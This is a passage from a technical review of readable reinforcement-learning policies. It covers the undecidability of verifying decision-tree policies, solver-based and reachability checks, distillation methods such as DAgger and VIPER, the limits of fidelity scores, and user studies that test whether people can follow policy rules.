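Supplying the missing numbers solves the problem for this tank but not in general, even when the dynamics are as simple as the tank's, where each action adds a fixed amount whatever the current state. Schilling, Lukina and colleagues (2023) proved in *Safety Verification of Decision-Tree Policies in Continuous Time* that for such systems no algorithm can always decide whether a tree policy will eventually reach its goal without first entering a forbidden state.

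The proof uses a decision tree to simulate a computer program. Two of the state variables serve as counters, and a third holds the program's current line number. The tree's questions identify the current line and check whether a counter is at zero, and the action at the end of the branch adds or subtracts one and moves to another line. A method that could always predict whether such a system reaches its goal could also predict whether any given program will ever stop, and no general method can do that. The question can be answered for a fixed number of steps, but it is then PSPACE-complete, and the known methods for solving such problems can take exponentially long.

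This is a worst-case result. Such a tree would not be used to run a waterworks, and the tank example took only two lines of reasoning. But the result shows that making rules easy to follow one at a time does not guarantee that their consequences are easy to find, even for a reader who knows π, f and φ exactly.

### Five kinds of unexpected condition

"Conditions that nobody planned for" covers several situations, and a readable rule helps much more with some than with others. The examples below use the tank and the office heater.

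| What is unexpected | Example | What a reader can see in the rule | What the rule leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| A new combination of known features | People are in the office and it is 31 °C inside | The action: the heater is set to 20 °C | Whether the action is sensible |
| Changed dynamics | Demand for water rises to 9 | The action for each reading, as before | Whether the action still works |
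| A faulty or missing input | The level sensor sticks at zero | The action for the false reading: pump on | That the reading is false |
| A relevant fact that no feature records | The water in the tank is contaminated | That the policy cannot respond to it | Which unrecorded facts matter |
| Other agents behave differently | Farmers fill their own cisterns when they hear that the tank is low | How the pump responds to the levels that result | How people respond to the pump |

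Readable rules are most useful for new combinations of features. A decision tree gives an action for every combination, including ones that never came up in training, so a reader can look up the action instead of guessing from familiar cases. An expert who guesses may be wrong because, as Schilling and colleagues note, a tree can give vastly different actions in two similar states, whereas a network usually gives similar actions in neighbouring states. The tank's pump, for example, runs at full power at 49 and not at all at 50.

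The rule is of little help when the dynamics change, because the rule itself stays the same. It helps somewhat more when an input is faulty. A reader who suspects that the sensor is stuck at zero can see that the pump will run until the tank overflows. If the sensor sends nothing, the one-line rule doesn't cover the case, and the result depends on the surrounding software, which might stop the program or reuse the last reading.

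Facts missing from a policy's inputs are harder to deal with than they seem. In the standard model, which Saulières describes, the agent receives only partial information about the state, called an observation. A readable policy has a short list of features, so anyone can check whether contamination is on it. But somebody has to think of contamination first, and there is no limit to what the list could leave out.

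For a single policy, other agents are part of the dynamics, but unlike the rest of the dynamics, they may react to what the policy does. Suppose two towns have identical tanks with identical rules, and their pumps share one water main. When both pumps run, each delivers only 2 units a step instead of 8. If both tanks are below 50, both pumps come on, each tank loses one unit a step, and both run dry. Neither rule contains a mistake that its reader could find. Marzari and colleagues list this as an open problem for machines too, since agents that each see only part of the situation can jointly break a requirement of the whole system.

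### Why validation is harder still

Predicting an outcome concerns one trajectory. Validation concerns all of them. König, Marton and colleagues (2026), in *VESPA*, define safety over n steps in the usual way:

for every s(0) in S₀ and every t ≤ n, s(t) is in S_safe

where S₀ is the set of possible starting states and S_safe is the set of acceptable ones. The word "every" makes the task lopsided. A single trajectory that leaves the safe set proves the policy unsafe, while a million that stay inside it prove nothing about the rest.

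If the town's demand can be any whole number from 0 to 9 at each step, then 60 steps allow 10⁶⁰ sequences of demand from a single starting level. The sequence with a demand of 9 at every step empties the tank. A reader who thinks of that sequence can see at once that the tank can run dry, but someone who doesn't could check plausible cases for years without finding this out.

A specification adds to the difficulty because it can allow many actions in a state, whereas a policy gives only one. Siu, Leahy and Mann (2023), in *Surprisingly Tricky Logic*, asked people whether the constraints on a robot team guaranteed that it would win a game of capture the flag. The constraints were valid only if every plan that satisfied them led to a win, so one permitted losing plan made them invalid, even if the robots would never have chosen it. Participants were right 45% of the time.

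Ordinary testing has the same weakness. König and colleagues studied six tree-based policies for the cart-pole task, in which a cart moves left or right to balance a pole. All six earned close to the highest possible return, and the reward fully covered the safety requirement, since a policy scored a point for each step until the pole fell or the cart left its permitted area. Yet the researchers could not verify any of the six as safe for 200 steps, and for one the guarantee ended after 27. Their method can raise false alarms, so this does not prove that all six fail, but they found actual failures for two. One of these two failed from only 12 of 100 million sampled starting states, so a test with a thousand random starts would have had about a 1 in 8,000 chance of finding a failure.

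A failure that rare may not matter if starting states are random, but it matters a lot when unexpected conditions make the states where it occurs common.

### How a solver checks a policy

A computer can search for the counterexample instead. Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama (2018), in *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction*, did this for decision trees with Z3, a program that looks for numbers satisfying a list of logical and arithmetical conditions or shows that there are none. For the tank with a good sensor, the method would work like this:

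1. Introduce a variable for the level at each step, from L(0) to L(60).
2. Require L(0) to be between 47 and 54.
3. For each step, combine the policy with the dynamics. Either L(t) is below 50 and L(t+1) = L(t) + 5, or L(t) is at least 50 and L(t+1) = L(t) − 3.
4. Add the opposite of the desired property: at least one of the levels is outside 47 to 54.
5. Ask the solver for numbers that meet all these conditions.

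If such numbers exist, they are a counterexample that gives the starting level and every step that follows. If the solver shows that none exist, the property holds from every permitted start, as it does here. To check the tank with the late sensor, one would let the pump's decision at step t depend on L(t−4), and the solver would find a trajectory that leaves the band.

Decision trees suit this method because each branch is a short list of inequalities that ends in one action. Bastani and colleagues applied it to a simplified version of Pong, in which a paddle has to keep a bouncing ball from reaching the bottom of the screen. Their tree had 31 nodes and played perfectly in 50 test games. Z3 nevertheless found a starting position, with the ball near the edge of the screen, from which the paddle moves back and forth and may miss. To cover games of any length, they checked whether a ball that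 starts in the upper half of the screen always returns there within a fixed number of steps. If it does, the same argument applies again from the new position.

*Equivalent and Compact Representations of Neural Network Controllers With Decision Trees* (2023) points out that writing out every step at once requires a separate copy of the policy for each step, which can make the formula too large to solve. The alternative is to work in stages and follow whole sets of states, as in the two-line argument about the tank. König and colleagues represent a set of states as a box, with a range for each feature. They cut the box wherever it crosses a branching point in the tree, so that every piece has a single action. Then they move each piece forward one step of the dynamics, check whether any of it has left the safe set, and repeat.

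Schilling and colleagues calculate that a tree with ℓ endings can produce up to ℓᵏ pieces in k steps, which is about a trillion for 4 endings and 20 steps. The boxes are also slightly larger than the true sets of reachable states, so a verdict of "safe" is a proof, but "unsafe" may be a false alarm.

König and colleagues also retrained failing policies from the regions where the check had found problems. This worked well for a car that has to rock its way out of a valley, where 53 of 60 runs produced a policy with a proof for all 200 steps. Retraining also helped with the cart-pole task, but no run reached a 200-step proof, mostly because the computer ran out of memory. Both problems are tiny compared with those in a hospital or a power grid, and the cart-pole state has only four features.

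### What a proof covers

A proof of this kind holds only for the modelled dynamics. Bastani and colleagues could not check whether their tree for the original Atari Pong ever loses, because they had no model of how that game's states change. Their first cart-pole proof covered ten steps and used a linear approximation to the physics. A check can also miss what happens between the moments it covers. Schilling and colleagues show how a drone could be inside its safe corridor at every checked moment and stray outside it in between, and they developed their method to cover these gaps.

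A more cautious model lets demand take any value from 0 to 8 and change at every step. With the pump on, the level stays the same or rises by up to 8, and with the pump off, it stays the same or falls by up to 8. A tank that starts between 42 and 57 never leaves that range. This short argument covers a vast number of demand sequences, including many that will never occur. It doesn't cover a demand of 9, so an engineer has to decide whether 9 is possible. Marzari and colleagues say that most methods assume known or accurately approximated dynamics, while real systems face disturbances and change over time. They leave open whether a guarantee should cover the policy, the whole loop, or a range of possible environments.

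The proof also covers only the property that somebody asked about. For a spacecraft landing on the moon, Kohler and colleagues give the example of asking a solver whether the policy would push the craft downwards in any state near the ground. They describe designing questions that cover all the risks as an open problem, and they used random questions in their own experiment. The building managers Luo and colleagues consulted had the same trouble listing their constraints.

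Checking a policy's advice for individual inputs can miss unsafe behaviour over time, as work on aircraft collision avoidance shows. ACAS Xu tells unmanned aircraft which way to turn to avoid another aircraft. Its original design used a very large lookup table, which engineers proposed replacing with a set of compact neural networks. In *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, Bak and Tran (2022) observe that these networks inspired a large body of verification research, most of which checked what advice the networks gave for particular inputs. But whether the aircraft collide depends on how both move after the advice is given. When Bak and Tran checked the networks' advice together with the aircraft's movement, they found cases in which the early prototype led to a collision. Verification tools still focus on single steps, and only three of those that Marzari and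 colleagues tabulate deal with more than one.

### What an expert still gains from reading the rules

The closed-loop argument shows that π is not enough by itself, but the reader may already know the rest. A water engineer knows what the pump delivers and roughly what the town uses, and would see at once that a demand of 9 must empty the tank. If told that the sensor runs four steps late, the engineer could also estimate the swings without simulating anything. Four extra steps of rising by 5 move the top of the band from 54 to 74, and four extra steps of falling by 3 move the bottom from 47 to 35. This comes close to the skill that de Regt and Dieks describe, and it requires knowing the rule as well as the engineering, because only the rule tells the engineer that the pump switches at a reading of 50.

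This is a good defence for conditions that the expert has recognised, but it is weaker when nobody has noticed that the sensor is late. Experts also learn the dynamics from experience with earlier controllers, so they may know less about states that those controllers avoided and a new policy visits often. One response is to give the expert a readable account of the dynamics too. Saulières treats this as a separate line of research, with methods that explain what information the agent receives and how its environment works.

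Readable rules also show what a model ignores, as Rudin argued for classifiers. With a policy, this can reveal a problem that a proof has missed. Schilling and colleagues proved that a decision tree with only two tests keeps the pole in the cart-pole task almost upright forever. If the pole is leaning left by more than a tiny amount, or is swinging left fast enough, the cart moves left; otherwise it moves right. The tree never uses the cart's position or speed, and the proof places no limit on them. But in the version of the task that König and colleagues used, a policy also fails if the cart leaves its permitted area. Anyone who reads the tree can see that it does not respond to the end of the track, and can ask for a second proof that the cart stays within bounds. Kohler and colleagues mention that other researchers have similarly used readable policies to detect behaviour aimed at something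 other than what the designers intended.

Simple rules also make a policy easier for a computer to verify. Schilling and colleagues verified a drone policy written as a 177-node tree in under seven minutes. The tree imitated a neural network that earlier researchers had also verified, but they had to divide the starting states into 16 groups, each of which took between 10 and 59 minutes.

The Pong tree shows how reading and machine checking can support each other. The solver found the dangerous starting position, which 50 perfect games had not revealed. Bastani and colleagues examined that case by hand and found a region of states in which the tree chose a clearly poor action. They added one question at the top of the tree to choose a safer action there. Lengthening the paddle slightly also solved the problem, without any change to the tree. With either repair, the solver proved in under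 five seconds that the policy never loses the simplified game.

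## How readable policies are made and scored without human readers

The Pong tree that Bastani and colleagues repaired began as a copy of a neural network, and many readable policies are made this way. Researchers train a network first, because networks are easier to train, and then fit a shorter policy to its choices. They can also train a tree from scratch, or search a record of behaviour for rules. A computer usually also scores the result, by measuring how often the readable policy agrees with the network, how much reward the policy earns, or how long its code takes to run.

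### Copying a network

The simplest kind of distillation is **behaviour cloning**. Researchers run the network, record each state and the action the network takes in it, and fit a tree to that data. The usual fitting program, CART, tries every feature and threshold and keeps the combination that best separates the states by action. It then repeats this within each of the two resulting groups until the tree reaches its size limit.

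The table contains only states that the network reached, so a tree fitted to it can fail in other states. Imagine a network that always heats the office before anyone arrives, so every occupied room in the table is already warm. The people and their computers keep it warm, so the network sets 15 °C, which counts as off. A tree can match every daytime entry with one rule: if anyone is in the room, set 15 °C. But if the tree starts heating a little late one morning, the staff might arrive to a room at 18 °C. The network would have turned the heating up, but the tree turns it off, and the room gets colder than any occupied room in the table. *Revisiting Open-Loop Execution in Robotics* (2026) describes the same process, known as compounding errors, in robots that imitate an expert.

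Stéphane Ross, Geoffrey Gordon and Andrew Bagnell proposed the standard remedy in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (2010), and tried it on a kart-racing game and Super Mario Bros. They called it DAgger, short for dataset aggregation. For distillation it works like this:

1. Run the network, record its states and actions, and fit a first tree.
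2. Let the tree run, and record the states that it gets into.
3. Ask the network what it would have done in each of those states.
4. Add these answers to the table and fit a new tree to all of it.
5. Repeat from step 2.

In the office, the second round would include the cold, occupied room along with the network's output for it, so the next tree would have to check the temperature. A network can label any number of states, whereas a human expert would soon tire of it.

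Over a task of H steps, a cloned policy can lose an amount of return that grows with H². *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* (2020) attributes this to the copy's inability to recover from a mistake. *How To Guide Your Learner* (2023) limits DAgger's loss to an amount that grows with μH, where μ is the most return that one wrong action can lose if the expert takes over immediately afterwards. With 1,000 steps and a μ of 5, μH is 200 times smaller than H². But if one wrong action can lose all the return, μ is about as large as H and the advantage disappears. *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* proves that questioning the expert brings no improvement in the worst case.

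*Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (2024) also raises the possibility that DAgger's practical benefits have little to do with the length of the task. In the largest comparison of distilled policies, Kohler and colleagues found that cloning did worse than DAgger on both classic control tasks, such as cart-pole, and simulated robots.

### Mistakes that matter more than others

DAgger treats every disagreement with the network as equally bad. Bastani and colleagues show why this can go wrong with an example, given here with illustrative numbers. A network walks left along a corridor for 98 steps, then goes down some stairs to a prize of 300 points. A copy that always goes left agrees with the network on 99 of the 100 steps it takes, but walks past the stairs and gets nothing. A copy that always goes right agrees on only one step in 100, but reaches a second prize worth almost 300 points. Counting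 agreements would rank the useless copy far above the good one.

Their method, VIPER, therefore gives each state a weight:

w(s) = V(s) − minₐ Q(s, a)

Here V(s) is the return to expect from state s if the network acts as usual, and Q(s, a) is the return to expect if it takes action a first and then acts as usual. The weight is how much return the worst action in that state would lose. In the cart-pole task, the weight is small when the pole is upright and still, because a push either way does little harm, and large when the pole is about to fall, because the wrong push loses the rest of the game. VIPER follows the steps of DAgger, but before fitting each tree it resamples the table so that states appear in proportion to their weight.

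VIPER's trees are much smaller than ordinary DAgger's because they use fewer branches for choices that hardly matter. To play Atari Pong perfectly, VIPER needed a tree of 769 nodes and DAgger one of 7,967. For a score one point short of perfect, the sizes were 127 and 3,459. A cart-pole tree needed only three nodes. The method was less successful on a simulated running robot called half-cheetah, where VIPER's tree had 9,757 nodes and still earned slightly less reward than the network, 4,014 against 4,189.

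VIPER computes the weights from the network's own estimates of return. If the network has never encountered a certain danger and wrongly rates it as harmless, VIPER gives those situations no extra weight when training the tree.

### Training the tree itself

Networks learn by gradient descent, which nudges each number in the model in whichever direction raises the return. This doesn't work on an ordinary tree. Moving a threshold from 20 °C to 20.01 °C usually changes no action at all, so there is no direction to follow. Silva and colleagues get around this by training a soft tree first. Each of its branching points computes a number between 0 and 1:

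μ(x) = 1 / (1 + exp(−α(β·x − φ)))

The features are x, β holds a weight for each feature, φ is the threshold and α controls how sharp the change is. If the result is 0.65, the soft tree combines the two branches' outputs, weighting one by 65% and the other by 35%. Every parameter now has some effect on the outcome, so gradient descent can adjust them all together.

Silva and colleagues compared two standard ways of making these adjustments, using a chain of four states in which the correct threshold was 2.5. With Q-learning, which trains the tree to estimate returns, the adjustments cancelled out at five thresholds, only one of which was correct. With policy gradient, which adjusts the action probabilities directly, the adjustments cancelled out at only one threshold, about 2.465. They therefore recommend policy gradient.

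A soft tree is hard to read because every branching point uses every feature, so the last step is to harden it. At each branching point, the method keeps only the feature with the largest weight, divides the threshold by that weight, and replaces the smooth curve with a plain comparison. Each leaf keeps only its most probable action. The same procedure can produce an if-then list if every "yes" leads straight to an action.

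Hardening can change the policy. For example, a branching point might put a weight of 0.9 on the room temperature and 0.1 on the temperature outside, with a threshold of 18 and an α of 1. The hardened version checks only whether the room is above 20 °C, because 18 divided by 0.9 is 20. If the room is at 19 °C and it is 15 °C outside, the weighted sum is 18.6, so the soft tree favours the branch for warm rooms by 65% to 35%, while the hardened tree takes the branch for cold ones. Good results from the soft tree therefore don't guarantee good results from the hardened one, and Silva and colleagues tested the hardened trees separately. These earned up to seven times as much reward as trees trained by an older method, and the team also tested them with human readers.

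### Finding rules in recorded behaviour

*Synthesising Reinforcement Learning Policies through Set-Valued Inductive Rule Learning* (Coppens, Steckelmacher and colleagues, 2021) presents a method for finding if-then rules that summarise a record of what a trained network did. The method adapts CN2, a 1989 rule-finding algorithm that searches for the best single rule, adds it to a list, and then searches for the next.

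Their main change lets the algorithm accept a set of equally good actions for each state. In one test, an agent walks to the top right corner of a 20-by-20 grid and loses points for stepping in mud near the middle. From most squares, going up and going right are equally good. The ordinary algorithm accepts only one action per state, so the researchers had to pick one at random, and the resulting rules divided the grid into a patchwork. The new version needed two rules: in the last column go up, and everywhere else go right. In later experiments, the set included any action whose probability was at least 90% of the best one's.

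These rules are easy to remember, but they lead straight through the mud. The reason lies in how the algorithm scores a candidate rule:

score = share of states covered × (rule's accuracy − accuracy of always giving that action)

Say a record has 1,000 states, and jumping is right in 600 of them. A rule for jumping that covers 200 states and is right in 180 of them scores 0.2 × (0.9 − 0.6) = 0.06. A rule that covers 20 states and is right in all of them scores 0.02 × (1 − 0.6) = 0.008. Broad rules score higher than rare exceptions, even perfectly accurate ones, though the exceptions may be what an expert reading the list most needs to know.

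Coppens and colleagues add a second phase to recover them. The network plays again, and whenever its action differs from the one the rules give, the algorithm attaches that state to the rule responsible, then searches for more detailed versions of that rule. On the grid, the first rule split into six, and the agent avoided the mud. In a Mario game, the first phase gave ten rules, seven of them for jumping, and a player who follows them can't finish the level because Mario also has to move right. After the second phase, the rules scored about as well as the network over 50 games, but one of the new rules had seven conditions, such as no brick in one square and no blue coin in another. The team suggests showing readers the ten simple rules first with the details underneath, though a reader who stopped at those ten would learn rules that can't finish the level.

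### Language models and rules

Language models can make such rules sound more natural. *Model-Agnostic Policy Explanations with Large Language Models* (2025) uses DAgger to distil a policy into a tree, then has a language model write explanations from the tree. But fluent text is hard to check, and two other projects tie the text more closely to rules.

Terra, Ahmed and colleagues (2026), in *Textual Explanations and Their Evaluations for Reinforcement Learning Policy*, let an engineer put questions such as "When will you uptilt?" to a controller that tilts mobile phone antennas. A language model translates the question into a database query, which picks out the relevant entries from a log of about 10,000 steps. Ordinary code then converts each measurement into a level such as "low" or "medium", groups similar entries, and keeps the conditions that the common entries in each group share.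 A fixed template puts these conditions into a sentence. The team also tried having three language models summarise the data, but the models left out some of the information and made errors in presenting the rest.

Someone who reads that the controller tilts an antenna up when interference is low will expect it to do so every time. Terra and colleagues therefore turn each condition back into a rule. Each rule's weight is the share of times that the controller took the action under that condition, and the program chooses the action with the most weight. If no rule applies, it uses the rule with the closest condition. The team can then run the rules in the simulator in place of the network.

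The rules failed at cart-pole and at landing a simulated spacecraft. The team attributes this to a few mistakes in critical states. On the antenna task, the rules performed almost as well as the network. One version agreed with the network on 80% of logged steps and earned 5.05 out of 10, compared with the network's 5.54. A cruder version, with only two levels per measurement, agreed on 70% of steps but earned 5.44, so the closer copy was the worse controller, as it was in the corridor.

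*Rule-Bottleneck Reinforcement Learning* (Tec, Xiong and colleagues, 2025) gives the language model a larger role. The tasks are deciding when to issue a limited number of heat warnings and which patients should get one of a few wireless monitors. At every step, the language model writes five candidate rules for the current state, and a small neural network, trained by reinforcement learning, selects one. The language model then derives an action from that rule and writes a short explanation. It also acts as a judge, answering three yes-or-no questions, including whether the rule alone would be enough to work out the best action. The answers count towards the reward.

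With equal training, this system earned more reward than PPO, a standard reinforcement learning method. The system still earned more on both versions of the patient task when PPO had 50 times as many training steps. Without the reward for good rules, the system did about as well at issuing heat warnings, but the judge rated the rules as much less predictive of the action.

Each decision comes with a readable rule, but there is no fixed list of rules to study in advance. Two of the example rules can conflict. One is to issue a warning if the heat index is above the past week's average. The other is not to issue one on a weekday above 95 °F unless the weekend forecast exceeds 100 °F. On a Tuesday at 97 °F, after a cooler week and with a mild weekend ahead, these rules require opposite actions, and a neural network chooses between them partly at random.

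Tec and colleagues also surveyed 40 participants, who compared these explanations with ones from a language model that reasoned step by step without the rule system. There were 21 valid responses about heat warnings and 20 about patients, and most favoured the rule-based explanations. This is weak evidence of better understanding, because participants didn't have to predict an action and the two explanations could be for different decisions. In the published sample case, one monitor is free and the instructions are to use a free monitor first. One explanation is for using the free monitor, and the other is for taking a monitor away from a patient. People who preferred the first explanation may have done so because they preferred the correct decision.

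### What 98% fidelity can hide

Most distillation methods are judged by fidelity. *Interpret Policies in Deep Reinforcement Learning using SILVER with RL-Guided Labeling* (2025) defines it in the usual way:

F = (1/|S|) × Σ 1{ π_copy(s) = π_network(s) }

S is a set of test states, and the term in the sum is 1 if both policies choose the same action and 0 if they don't. F is therefore the percentage of states in S where the policies agree, so its value depends on which states are chosen.

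Suppose a test set has 10,000 states from ordinary running, of which 9,900 are common and 100 are rare. A copy disagrees with the network on 120 of the common states and 80 of the rare ones.

| States | Number | Agreements | Fidelity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common | 9,900 | 9,780 | 98.8% |
| Rare | 100 | 20 | 20% |
| All | 10,000 | 9,800 | 98% |

The copy would score 98% while getting four out of five rare states wrong, because errors on rare states can lower its score by at most one percentage point. If a cold spell or a broken sensor made rare states half of those encountered, fidelity would fall to about 59%, even though neither policy had changed.

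Holding back some data for testing doesn't solve this problem, because rare states are no more common in the held-out data. *Formal Verification of Learned Multi-Agent Communication Policies via Decision Tree Distillation* (2026) tests its trees on 20,000 state-action pairs not used to fit them, which guards against trees that have merely memorised their examples.

Even at 98% fidelity, disagreements add up over a long run. The office heater makes 96 choices a day. If disagreements were independent, the chance of a whole day without one would be 0.98⁹⁶, or about 14%. Real disagreements tend to cluster, so the true chance could be much higher, but it can't be calculated from fidelity alone. *Critic-Driven Voronoi-Quantization for Distilling Deep RL Policies to Explainable Models* (2026) criticises most distillation methods for relying only on how closely the behaviour matches when they could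 also use the value of each action, as VIPER does.

### Trees that act and trees that describe

How much fidelity matters depends on whether the tree replaces the network. If it does, as in An and colleagues' heating system, fidelity is useful only for predicting how well the tree will perform, and running the tree is a better way to find out.

In *Interpretable Policy Distillation for Power Grid Topology Control* (2026), a decision tree trained to copy a neural network earned 23.3% more reward than the network over 100 test runs on a simulated grid. It kept the grid running for the full three weeks in 59 runs, against 37 for the network. This benefits an operator who installs the tree, but one who keeps the network and uses the tree to understand it would expect the grid to survive in many cases where it doesn't.

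A copy can also match the original's score and still behave differently. *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Physics-Aware Policy Distillation* (2026) describes a tree that balanced a pole for all 1,000 steps in each of 50 runs. The network it copied kept the pole almost still with small, smooth pushes. The tree had only a few levels of force, so it switched rapidly between them and the pole kept swinging. A test that records only success or failure would rate the two as equal, but the difference would matter to an engineer choosing a motor.

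When the tree only describes the network, its fidelity limits how well any reader can predict the network's actions. A reader who followed the tree in the table above perfectly would still be wrong about the network's action in 80% of the rare states. The tree can also suggest faults that the network doesn't have. The Pong tree might miss the ball from a starting position that was not a problem for the original network, although Bastani and colleagues could not rule out other faults in the network.

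The two uses also call for different test states. A tree that will replace the network should be tested on the states the tree itself reaches, which are the ones DAgger collects. A tree that explains a network still in control should be tested on the states the network reaches, including the unusual ones its overseer is there to handle. Saulières lists VIPER among the methods that explain an opaque policy by building a substitute for it, but Bastani and colleagues wanted trees they could verify and run.

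### Scoring 40,000 policies

Agreement and reward don't measure how readable a policy is. Most researchers have either assumed that a tree must be readable or counted its nodes. The trees in *Formal Verification of Learned Multi-Agent Communication Policies via Decision Tree Distillation* have about 1,800 branching points at one depth limit and 4,200 at another, yet the paper describes them as providing an interpretable audit trail. Counting nodes is also a poor way to compare a tree with a formula or a small network, which don't have the same kind of nodes.

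Kohler and colleagues looked for a measure that works for any form of policy. They took trained networks for 16 tasks from a public collection and distilled them into about 40,000 policies of 15 classes. The classes were linear formulas, five sizes of ordinary tree, five sizes of oblique tree (which tests a weighted sum of features at each branching point) and four sizes of small neural network. About 35,000 of the policies were for classic control tasks, 5,000 for simulated robots and only 400 for Atari games, so the evidence is mostly about easy problems.

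Two proxies measure the two senses of simulatability. The time a computer takes to choose one action represents the effort of working out that action by hand, and the policy's size in bytes represents the effort of reading all of it.

At first, these measurements barely differed between policies of the same class, even when one had many times more parameters than another, because a single library command such as "predict" can run a thousand multiplications at once. Kohler and colleagues therefore "unfolded" each policy into plain Python code that does one operation at a time. For a car that has to climb out of a valley, the unfolded linear policy computes a sum for each of three actions, such as 0.969 × position − 30.830 × velocity + 0.575, and picks the action with the largest sum. Once unfolded, larger policies took longer to run and more space to store.

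Trees were then faster to run than neural networks, since a tree uses only one of its paths for each action. When policies were scored by size, a network could score better than a tree with a similar number of parameters, as Lipton had suggested. Kohler and colleagues also note that the scores agree with earlier studies in which people found trees easier to understand than equations. However, those studies were about classifiers, and no person read any of the 40,000 policies.

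No class of policy gave the best balance of readability and reward on every task. A small neural network did best at landing a spacecraft, and a tree did best at Pong. Up to a point, making the spacecraft policy more readable did not reduce its reward, and only policies above a certain level of readability solved Pong. This may be because a simple policy is less likely to pick up accidental details of its training data. But none of the policies solved the submarine game Seaquest, which has 180 features. The number of features was by far the most useful predictor of how quickly a task's good policies would run.

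They also measured how long policies took to verify, and the time rose exponentially as the networks' readability scores worsened. They timed only neural networks, because trees need different verification software and the times would not have been comparable. The result supports using smaller networks, but it doesn't show that trees are quicker to verify.

Scores like these are useful for comparing reading effort on a scale that no study with human readers could match. A hospital's engineers can use them to find that one candidate policy takes ten times as many operations to follow as another that earns the same reward. But the scores are rough even as measures of reading effort. A processor can multiply two decimals about as easily as it compares them, but a person can't. Changing "s[0]" to "room_temperature" makes a program longer, and so worse by the count of bytes, but much easier for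 a building manager to follow.

Another gap that Kohler and colleagues note is that an operator may have to read a policy repeatedly until a task ends. When they added up the running time over whole episodes, the trade-off between readability and reward stayed the same. This total still covers only the effort of working out each action once the state is known. The one-line rule for the water tank in the previous section gets the same scores whether the sensor is prompt or late, although the tank overflows only with the late one. A simulation could reveal the overflow, but not whether a water engineer who had read the rule would have expected it.

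## Experiments in which people apply the rules to a given situation

The simplest way to test whether people can follow a readable policy is to give them the rules, describe a state and ask what the policy will do. Experimenters can also write the same policy in several forms to see which people follow best. Researchers have tried this with policies that balance a pole, drive a car along a highway and play Ms. Pac-Man. Participants could always consult the rules while they answered.

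### Tracing a cart-pole policy

Silva and colleagues trained decision trees and if-then lists, then surveyed 15 people online to see whether these were easier to use than a neural network. Each participant received a tree, a list and a small network as policies for the cart-pole task, and worked out what each policy would do in five states. They then rated their agreement with statements such as "The model's logic is easy to follow" on a scale from 1 to 7. The researchers also timed the participants.

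Participants rated the tree and the list well above the network and finished faster with both. Even with only 15 people, the differences were very unlikely to have arisen by chance. But Silva and colleagues measured interpretability by the ratings and efficiency by the times, and they did not report how many answers were right. A quick wrong answer from someone using the tree would therefore have counted in the tree's favour.

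The network was also much simpler than most. The best cart-pole network had no hidden layers, so it only multiplied each feature by a weight and added up the results. The researchers simplified its weights to spare participants frustrating arithmetic. Participants who saw the original version afterwards consistently said they would have given up on it. The study therefore probably understates how much harder it is to trace a network by hand.

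The test could not detect an important difference in performance between the tree and the list. Trees made by this method earned an average of 499.5 points at cart-pole, out of a maximum of 500, while the lists earned 414.4. A participant who traced every state correctly would have had no reason to suspect that the list might drop the pole sooner. Participants had to give only single actions, yet one of the statements they rated afterwards was "I understand the behavior represented within the model".

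### Four ways of writing down a driving policy

In *Towards Reconciling Usability and Usefulness of Explainable AI Methodologies*, Tambwekar and Gombolay (2023) report a larger experiment with 231 people from Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. The policy drove a simulated car on a three-lane highway. Each participant saw the policy in one of four forms: a decision tree, a plain text description, a simplified text with indented lines, or a program made of if-else statements.

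Participants first watched a one-minute video of the car driving. They then saw four eight-second clips, chose the car's next actions from five options after each clip, and said how confident they were. Next, they answered the same four questions again with the policy to help them. One of the measures was a score for how much they had improved:

score = Σ c₂δ₂ − Σ c₁δ₁

Each sum covers the four questions, and the subscripts 1 and 2 stand for the first and second attempts. δ is +1 for a right answer and −1 for a wrong one, and c is the person's confidence, from 0.2 to 1. Someone who got all four wrong with moderate confidence (0.6) and then all four right while very confident (0.8) would score 3.2 − (−2.4) = 5.6. The formula penalises a confident mistake more than a hesitant one, which makes sense for anyone supervising a machine.

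On the second attempt, people with the tree answered an estimated 1.26 more of the four questions correctly than people with the simplified text, and 1.14 more than people with the plain text. The tree and the program also led to better scores than the simplified text. Tambwekar and Gombolay report differences between formats rather than the share of correct answers, so people with the tree may have answered nearly every question correctly or only made fewer mistakes than the others.

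Participants rated the simplified text more useful than the tree or the program, and found the program harder to use than the other three formats. One person said the program made them "second guess" their first answer, and another called it "functionally useless". The format made no significant difference to how much people trusted the system. A company that asked its customers which format they preferred would probably have picked the simplified text, although people predicted the car's behaviour better with the tree.

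Half the participants first watched a video in which the car crashed, and the other half watched one in which it reached the finish line. The same policy controlled the car in both videos. Participants who saw the crash had a worse attitude to the system afterwards, but they predicted its actions no less accurately.

### One study in two papers

*Specifying and Interpreting Reinforcement Learning Policies through Simulatable Machine Learning* (Tambwekar, Silva and colleagues, 2022) had already described this experiment. Both papers report 231 participants, the same procedure and the same estimates to three decimal places, so they count as one study.

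The two papers give different accounts of where the policy came from. The 2023 paper presents the four formats as products of a method that turns learned policies into trees. According to the 2022 paper, the tree came from a collection written by online workers, who had seen only pictures and a description of the highway. They built trees up to four levels deep from a fixed list of conditions and actions. If so, participants read a policy that a person had made up, which may have been closer to their own idea of driving than a trained policy would be.

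Only 46 of the 231 participants reported having computing experience. According to the earlier paper, people with little experience predicted better with the simplified text than with the tree, by about one question out of four. This seems to contradict the main result, because if most participants had done that much better with text, the tree could hardly have led by more than one question overall.

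The likeliest explanation is that the headline figures describe the people with computing experience, and that the figures for everyone else are adjustments to subtract from them. This is a common way to set up such a regression, though neither paper spells it out. The results would then look like this:

| Comparison | Measure | Some computing experience | Little or none |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tree over simplified text | Right answers out of 4 | 1.26 | 0.25 |
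| Tree over plain text | Right answers out of 4 | 1.14 | 0.09 |
| Tree over simplified text | Improvement score | 2.52 | 0.36 |
| Program over simplified text | Improvement score | 1.41 | −0.02 |

On this reading, the tree's clear advantage comes from only 46 people, about a dozen for each of the four formats. For the other participants, the format hardly affected prediction. Most domain experts are likely to resemble these other participants, since a doctor or a building manager may never have seen a decision tree with thresholds. Tambwekar and Gombolay conclude more cautiously that computing experience makes trees and programs more useful relative to text, and they recommend fitting the format to the person.

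The study also lacked a group that answered the questions twice without any explanation. Everyone saw the same clips both times, so some of the improvement may have come from seeing them again. This doesn't affect the comparison between formats, but it makes it unclear how much any of them helped.

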